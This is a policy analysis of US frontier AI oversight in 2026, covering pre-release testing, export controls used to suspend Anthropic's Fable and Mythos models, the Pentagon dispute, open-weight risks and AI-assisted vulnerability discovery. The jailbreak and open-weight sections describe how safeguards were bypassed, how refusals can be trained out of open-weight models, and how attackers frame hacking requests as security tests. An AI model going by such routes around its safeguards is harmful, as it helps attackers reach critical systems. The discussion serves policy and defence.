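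### The case for speed and secrecy

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was a leading opponent of the May draft. He reportedly called the president on the morning of the planned signing to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that he had also begun to worry that a voluntary review could later become mandatory. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also lobbied Trump, but Musk and Meta denied it.

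Sacks welcomed the revised order, calling the change from 90 days to "up to" 30 "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that he also said the order should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to every new version of an existing model.

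A ninety-day review lasts about as long as the lag Raschka found between the best open-weight and closed models, so a company could finish a review just as an open-weight competitor caught up. But a review delays only a model's release, not the research on its successor, so it need not shrink the American lead. The main drawbacks are lost sales and a longer wait for honest users.

Limiting reviews to big advances makes sense because CAISI and the NSA have too few experts to study every minor update. But a developer may not know how big an advance is until someone has tested the model. Small improvements can also add up, so a model might cross a dangerous threshold without any single version seeming like a big advance.

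Some secrecy is plainly necessary. A published benchmark would give attackers ideas, and a company that knew the questions could train its model to fail them to avoid being covered. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an opinion column, adds that the real purpose of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new methods of attack and defense, which it would want to keep private anyway. The column also argues that the public is not missing a meaningful safety certificate, because no agency can certify a model as safe for every use.

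These are good reasons to hide the test questions and the results for particular models, at least until defenders have fixed the weaknesses, but they don't justify hiding the rules. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares the reviews to export controls, under which the government has long published technical thresholds, such as limits on chip performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

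Hacking ability is harder to measure than a chip's speed, but a rough public screen is possible. The government could announce that any model able to complete a certain simulated attack on a company network must go on to the classified tests. Developers would then know whether their models needed classified testing, and the classified questions would stay secret.

### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes to the order, leaving most of it intact. First, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers to assess models and evaluation standards independently. These centers are nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and part of MITRE. Second, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organization does.

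The research centers already have secure buildings, suitable staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the program that checks cloud services before agencies use them.

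The proposal would make the assessments more independent of the companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and a laboratory that depends on defense contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark was poor. Even so, having a second group of experts would make it more likely that someone notices a mistake. Publishing criteria for partners would be even easier, and the administration could do it without revealing anything about the tests.

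The federation would leave the system voluntary, so a company could still refuse to submit its model.

### Should testing be mandatory?

Several proposals would change that. Draft bills reported by The Next Web would give CAISI permanent legal authority, require companies to submit models, and let CAISI set conditions on their release. The FRONTIER Act, which is before Congress, includes independent evaluations and rules on risk management and corporate governance. According to De Mooy, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes independent audits and security testing for frontier systems.

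Trahan wants the government to accredit private organizations to work inside the leading companies, according to thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. These organizations would assess safety practices and call in federal or state enforcers when a company fell short. She argues that the government can't check every model itself. Evaluators inside a company would also be better able to notice an agent escaping during a test than officials who receive the finished model.

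Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led "Frontier AI Standards Body" in July 2026. Lawfare compares it to FINRA, the private organization that American brokers pay to regulate them under government supervision. CAISI would struggle to match AI companies' salaries, while such a body could come closer. But it would depend on the industry for funding, and allies might hesitate to accept an American body of this kind as an international authority.

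Some states have acted before Congress. Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois requires safety audits and that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. A company could face different requirements in different states, which is one of the better arguments for a single federal law.

A law could require testing without giving officials a veto. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit each major new model to the government, which would have a fixed period, such as 30 days, to test it. The company could then release the model unless officials used some other legal power to stop it. Companies that already give the government early access would lose almost nothing. The law would mainly affect companies that refuse, which are the ones the government most needs to know about.

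## What happens when a government restricts a company's model?

The United States has no law that requires a license to release an AI model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models it had just released. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that this was the first time the US government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

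### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private groups helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

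Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way around the safeguards. The government learned of their report. According to David Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to block every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone.

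The government relented in two stages. On June 26 it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available to the public again the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter that Reuters saw. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

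Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is more specific about what the company promised. Anthropic will give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Under the executive order of June 2, this sort of help was supposed to be voluntary, but four weeks later Anthropic could lose its best products if it stopped helping.

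### How serious was the jailbreak?

Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic said the jailbreak was minor. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to find some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration code.

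One of those models, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese. If Anthropic's tests were sound, cutting foreigners off from Fable did not keep this ability from them.

Anthropic was testing its own product, though, and the government has not published its evidence. They may disagree partly about what a breach implies. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It says the Amazon technique only got requests within this margin past the filters. An official might reasonably worry that someone who can do that will soon get dangerous requests through too.

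Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more legitimate programming work. Anthropic says that CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old ones, it is hard to see why the model had to be unavailable while Anthropic improved them.

Officials may have had reasons other than the jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. That would be a better argument for a short delay than the jailbreak. But the security concern applies equally to American and foreign users, and Transformer concludes that the government wanted to block the model for everyone and used export controls because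 they were available.

Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two more theories. Anthropic may have angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company, or the ban may have been part of Anthropic's ongoing feud with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did celebrate the ban, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders can't tell which reason mattered most.

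### Is using a model an export?

The government has not published the legal basis for its order. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which also restrict chips. These rules cover "technology" as well as goods, and technology includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item.

These rules apply even inside the United States and can take effect quickly. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce can also require a license for a particular item by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

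Whether the rules allow a ban like the one in June depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting.

The model's weights are the easiest case, because they are a piece of technology that someone could copy and send abroad. But Fable is a hosted model, so its weights stay where they are, however many foreigners ask it questions. A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people it needed to fix the jailbreak. (Permanent US residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.)

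Export controls might also cover the model's answers. A design for a missile guidance system is equally useful to an enemy whether it comes from a stolen file or a chatbot, and Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers both. The company that runs the model would be the exporter, and it could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering, because civil penalties for illegal exports don't depend on intent.

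The law exempts published information, but that may not help much. A model can combine scattered public facts into something nobody has published, and an answer to one person isn't a publication.

This argument may apply too broadly. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with plain questions and no jailbreaks. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. If the argument is right, the whole industry may already be breaking export law.

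Obeying the law would also be very difficult. The same answer might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export for a South African in Texas, and be illegal to give a Russian in Moscow. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A service with such controls could have to check the passports of hundreds of millions of users.

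The broadest theory, and the weakest, is that any foreign use of the model is an export, even if the user only asks for a recipe. When someone in Paris uses Fable, the software isn't sent there, and export controls have not traditionally covered remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. There is a similar doubt about the November rule on rented chips.

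Commerce could avoid the problem by arguing that Fable's safeguards sometimes failed, so only a ban on all foreign users would reliably keep controlled answers from those not allowed to receive them. But then the ban's legality would depend on how good the safeguards were, which the two sides disagreed about.

Restricting a model also raises a free-speech question. In the 1990s, the researcher Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get an export license before publishing his encryption software, and a district court agreed that software could be protected speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to accept a government approval system for new models if Congress creates it by law.

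### GPT-5.6 and the licensing claim

On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 to the public. The government asked it to start with a small group of partners, and OpenAI agreed and told officials who the partners were. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," Altman wrote. On July 8, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad one.

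The Center for American Progress argues that these two cases created a de facto licensing system. No rule required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen its closest competitor lose two models for refusing a similar request, so officials hardly needed to threaten it. The June order's disclaimer about licensing gives companies little reassurance when officials can use a different law.

The claim seems broadly right for the few American companies at the frontier. "Licensing" may even make the process sound fairer than it is. An applicant for an ordinary license knows what it has to prove, roughly when it will get an answer, and how to appeal. Anthropic knew none of these things on June 12, and it had already launched its product. Transformer calls this the worst version of a licensing regime.

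Still, most of these critics accept that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous release. Under a purely voluntary system, officials could only ask a company to reconsider a release that would help criminals shut down hospitals. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic said on the day of the ban that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by law. Amodei had proposed such a power in an essay shortly before the letter arrived.

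The case for this power is strongest when the developer is about to publish a model's weights, because it can't undo that. Officials can more safely wait for better evidence about a hosted model, since the company can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did. Waiting is still risky, because an attacker may do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Distrust between Anthropic and the government began with an argument over what the military could do with Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

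In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to trust with killing, and that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address.

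On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March the department formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Congress wrote these laws to keep products that might be used for spying or sabotage out of government systems.

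Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues for the Pentagon that a military that depends on an AI system needs to know it will work, and can't plan properly if the supplier keeps control over some lawful uses. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier. Anthropic accepted this and repeatedly offered to help the department switch. The lawsuits are about whether the government could also punish Anthropic for refusing.

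### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two labels in different courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | Section 3252, on defense purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
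| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
| Result | Label unlawful | Label stands |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly get into Claude after the Pentagon installed it. Its remaining argument was that officials did not trust the company.

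The Washington court applied a broader law. The majority held that training Claude not to do certain things counts as manipulating it. The definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Both rulings can be right about what the laws mean, because the laws are worded differently. Their findings about why the Pentagon acted are much harder to reconcile.

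All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on the Washington court's reading an official could label any of them a supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the same reasoning could cover any software company that can push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now use the label against any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes.

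For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and the California injunction against the other label remains in force.

Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration urged the court to refuse on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Full courts seldom grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels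 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who watches the government's own use?

AI companies monitor their ordinary customers for misuse, but Anthropic can't do this with the Pentagon. Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies, gives each request a risk score. Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitoring software can't block anything. The two restrictions that caused the dispute were only promises in a contract. If the Pentagon had accepted them and then violated them, Anthropic would probably not have found out.

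In January 2026, Hegseth instructed his department to put the "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Under that term, the military's use of these models is limited only by the law, mostly as the department's own lawyers interpret it. Courts can correct that interpretation, but somebody has to sue first, and people under secret surveillance rarely know they have a reason to.

Hegseth had a point when he said that no supplier should hold a veto over the military, since an elected government answers to voters and a company like Anthropic doesn't. But the same reasoning supports public oversight of how the military uses the model. One modest step would be to let an independent official with the right security clearance read the risk scores that Claude Gov already records and report serious abuses to Congress. The company would gain no control over operations, and the military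 would know that its use of the model could be reviewed.

Froman concludes from the two disputes that the government, not the companies, will now decide whether a model or a particular use of it is too dangerous. An agency with that authority can keep a powerful model from the public while using it with very few limits.

### Limits on the power to block a model

Most of the proposals for a better system would let the government block a model but make it explain itself.

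With published standards, companies would know in advance what might get a model withdrawn. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's account of June is right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. A scale like this would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about. But the companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so the government should set the level at which it acts.

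Outside assessment would help settle the facts. In June, the public had to choose between the company's description of the jailbreak and a former official's. Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model only in light of a third-party assessment, with protection against political favoritism.

The Center for American Progress wants any restriction to be temporary and public, with a right to challenge it in court and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn it. These protections should apply whichever law the government uses. Otherwise, officials would pick the law with the fewest protections.

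Courts are slow compared with AI development. Judge Lin ruled almost six months after the Pentagon's formal designation, and the Washington court refused in April to suspend the ban while it considered the case. With rivals only months behind, a company that won after six months could find its model no longer worth much. Commerce lifted the June controls after 18 days, before any court had decided whether they were legal.

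A time limit would deal with much of this problem. For example, officials could block a model for two weeks on fairly weak evidence, since a short delay does limited harm and a missed danger could do a lot. To extend the block, they would have to convince a judge, in a closed hearing if the evidence was secret. In Fable's case, the government would have had time to examine the jailbreak, and then would have had to show that it was as serious as Sacks said.

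Congress would have to create such a system. Mark and Scher argue that courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such a large power without a new law, and that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. They also advise lawmakers to state exactly when a company gains a right to develop its model, so it is clear what the government is taking away if it later says no.

The Center for American Progress considers two recent bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to address some of these issues. The Remote Access Security Act has gone further and passed the House. It would bring foreign remote use of controlled technology under export law, which would give a ban like the one in June a firmer legal basis. If Congress passed it without any of the limits above, the government would have more power to switch models off, with no new duty to justify doing so.

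## What can be done once a dangerous capability is freely available?

Anthropic could shut Fable off within hours of receiving the government's letter in June 2026. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running it. Once an open-weight model gains a dangerous ability, defenders have to protect whatever an attacker might target.

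### Why monitoring ends

When people run an open-weight model privately, its developer can't see what they ask it or cut off those who misuse it. Users can also remove its safeguards. The filters around a hosted model are separate programs, so someone running the model privately can leave them out. Refusals are trained into the model itself, but a user can undo them by training it further on examples of harmful questions with full answers. This takes far less compute than the original training.

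If Anthropic bans a criminal from Claude but an open-weight model is just as good at hacking, the criminal loses very little. Monitoring still matters for abilities that only the best hosted models have, but those abilities keep changing as open models catch up.

Withdrawing something that is already public seldom works. One example is Artex, a free hacking program that a Chinese security engineer put online in the summer of 2026. Artex has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one, such as DeepSeek, GPT or Claude, and describe the target in ordinary language. The FBI warned in November that some attackers had gone from picking a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). The engineer removed Artex on October 8, but copies kept circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites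 a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet by late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers.

Attackers mostly use Artex with Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. These are cheap, and the FBI saw no sign of guardrails when a user presented an attack as a security test, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. The providers could start refusing such requests, but attackers could then run an open-weight model themselves.

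### The case for open weights

A government could forbid its own companies to publish powerful weights, but it would lose substantial benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model's internals and test whether its safeguards survive further training. With a hosted model, they can usually only submit questions, and the company may withdraw the model mid-study. Open-weight models also limit how much OpenAI and Anthropic can charge.

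Open-weight models also free users from depending on a few suppliers. When Anthropic shut off Fable, customers around the world lost it for more than two weeks because of a dispute in Washington. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers would have been unaffected. This is a strong argument for open weights in countries that have no frontier company of their own.

Defenders need capable models too. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers to need the most advanced security tools, but has given its restricted model to only about 200. A small software company without access could check its code with an open-weight model.

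A developer could preserve most of these benefits by giving a new model to defenders first and publishing the weights several months later. But American law can't make Z.ai wait, so defenders should assume that a new hacking ability will soon be available to everyone and prepare for it.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The main way to prepare is to give defenders a head start, so they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good tool. Anthropic (2026) tried this on April 7, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and had already found serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to members of a new program, Project Glasswing, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the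 Linux Foundation.

Glasswing started with about 50 partners. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency are now members, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them serious. Mythos Preview also found a way to attack wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificate a browser uses to check that it has reached a real bank's website.

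Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. As of May 22, its results for serious vulnerabilities were as follows:

| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Turned out to be real and serious | 1,094 |
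| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some unchecked reports, because certain maintainers asked to have them directly.)

Outside security firms did most of the checks, so the finding that about 90% of the vulnerabilities were real is fairly trustworthy. But maintainers had patched only 14% of the ones Anthropic reported. Many of the reports were recent, and the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days, so that share should have risen later. Even so, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

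Companies can patch their own code faster. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. About two months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that on August 27 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI then also planned a restricted release, with the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model available at first only to trusted testers.

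### The Treasury's clearinghouse

If fifty companies scan the same open-source program, its maintainer may get fifty reports of the same bug. In a June order, President Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to prevent this. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened in mid-July, and the Treasury runs it with the Pentagon and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The White House declined to name the companies taking part, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026).

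Companies report vulnerabilities to the clearinghouse through a system at Carnegie Mellon University. Software removes the duplicates and ranks the rest, and engineers from government and industry work on the most urgent. The clearinghouse then notifies the people who maintain the affected software and helps get patches to operators such as banks and utilities.

Specialists interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) had many doubts about the clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, of the security firm Corridor, said the private sector was already doing this work well, and that Congress had given the government's part to CISA before the administration cut the agency's staff. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, so reports might wait there for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc,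 who runs Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting bugs directly to the software's maintainers.

They were more hopeful about the narrower job of telling operators what to patch first. A small water company facing hundreds of updates can't easily judge which ones matter, while the government knows something about what foreign spies and criminal gangs are looking for. Gold Eagle can probably help most with this.

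A central list of unpatched vulnerabilities would also be an attractive target for theft. Because the White House told the Treasury to consult the NSA, some companies may fear that the agency will use a vulnerability for spying before anyone fixes it. The administration could reduce both worries by collecting only the vulnerabilities that need national coordination and publishing how quickly it passes them on.

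Companies also want legal protection when they share what they know. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) notes that the main federal law providing it was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it.

### How a six-month head start shrinks

Estimates of the gap between closed and open-weight models range from about three to ten months, but defenders can't use all of that time. Suppose an American company finishes a model on January 1, 2027, and an open-weight model with the same hacking ability appears on July 1. The government reviews the American model for a month, so trusted partners get it on February 1. A maintainer then needs two weeks to write a patch, the average for serious bugs that Mythos Preview found, and operators need another 60 days to install it.

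To be safe by July 1, operators must have the patch by May 2, so the maintainer must hear about the bug by April 18. The partners get the model on February 1, which gives them 76 days to find and confirm bugs. If the maintainer takes 90 days to write the patch instead of 14, the partners must report the bug the day they get the model.

Other gaps give the following results, with everything else unchanged.

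| Gap | Open-weight model appears | Last day to report a bug | Time to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | April 1 | January 17 | None |
| 4 months | May 1 | February 16 | 15 days |
| 6 months | July 1 | April 18 | 76 days |
| 10 months | November 1 | August 19 | 199 days |

Shortening the gap from six months to four cuts the time for finding bugs by about four-fifths, because the review, the patch and the installation take as long as before. The government could restore some of that time by letting the partners start on January 1, during its review. With a four-month gap, they would have 46 days instead of 15.

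Each day saved on installation would help just as much, and it would also help against bugs that people find without AI. The 60 days are only an assumption, though. A browser can update itself overnight, while a power company may have to wait months for a chance to shut down a control system.

### The PHP flaws

The example assumes that attackers learn nothing until they have a model of their own. In October 2026 they learned sooner.

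PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In August, researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project, found two flaws in PHP that together could let a stranger take over a web server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. A person decided where to look, and an AI model helped find the flaws.

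The flaws come from how PHP abruptly stops and cleans up when a request uses too much memory. OVHcloud's *php2shell* explains that an attacker could trigger this while PHP was still preparing the request by uploading a file of exactly the right size, so that PHP cleaned up half-finished data. The other flaw let one visitor's request read data left over from the previous request.

The PHP team planned to publish its fixes on October 21. The day before, a consultant posted the flaws' reference numbers online, having heard there was no embargo. Chainguard then released its own fix more than six hours early, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Someone had tried the attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers as early as October 17, and Amazon doesn't know how that person learned of it. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before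 the official announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it.

The researchers and the PHP team had about two months' head start and kept the secret for most of it, but they used that time to prepare the fixes. Most website owners could start installing the fixes only when they became public, and attackers can use a public fix to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3's attack on Firefox showed.

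Many website owners had no official fix to install. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that about 73% of PHP installations were running versions the PHP team no longer supported. OVHcloud, a French hosting company, wrote its own fixes for eight old versions and says it protected more than six million websites without their owners doing anything. Other organizations took their sites offline, including Australia's cyber agency, whose site carried its advice about the flaws.

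Three weeks later there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. An attacker had to know which version of PHP a server was running, and the attack was harder on a real website than in a demonstration. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Perhaps it had, but the emergency patching and shutdowns must have prevented some break-ins, though nobody knows how many.

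PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying memory problem since 2024. Work on it "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months", according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. AI companies can now find bugs faster than groups this small can fix them, so paying for more maintainers looks like one of the cheapest defenses available.

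### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption is harder to replace than a web server's software, so the best time to find a weakness is before anyone depends on the method. Mythos Preview did this in July 2026 with HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described the attack, which cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards competition the next day. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought AI had become good at breaking codes at an ideal moment, because the world is choosing new encryption methods anyway.

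The next findings concerned encryption that people already use. On December 2, US agencies called for rapid upgrades, and the NSA warned that recent discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat". According to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research.

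On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind widely used encryption and had told the government. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public. They would keep their methods secret, and they were restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. Anthropic said the weaknesses don't affect the new US standards for post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics.

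The companies announced no pause, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. In an essay that month, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favored careful disclosure but also opposed slowing research, since nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

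The evidence mostly weighs against pausing research into these weaknesses. Two competing companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, so a third could too, and it might not tell anyone. The best argument for a pause is that rivals' models are some months behind, and spies could steal any attack that is written up. But a pause would leave defenders knowing less about what they need to replace. Continuing the research while keeping the methods secret seems the better compromise.

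Secrecy makes the companies' reassurance hard to check. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that when Anthropic published other, more theoretical results on November 30, a group of respected cryptographers examined them and found no practical break in the current standards. A similar group could examine the unpublished findings in confidence and tell the public how urgent the danger is.

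A six-month head start would not be enough to replace encryption everywhere. The new standards have existed since 2024, but every bank, phone maker and government office has to adopt them. New encryption also can't protect messages that a spy agency has already copied and may later learn to decrypt.

### Checking who rents computers

Kimi K3 would need 35 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold its 2.8 terabytes of weights. Most criminals would have to rent these chips from a cloud provider.

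Companies that rent out large amounts of compute could verify customers' identities first. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American providers verify their foreign customers' identities. Providers could also share the names of customers they have banned for hacking, and keep records that help police trace attacks.

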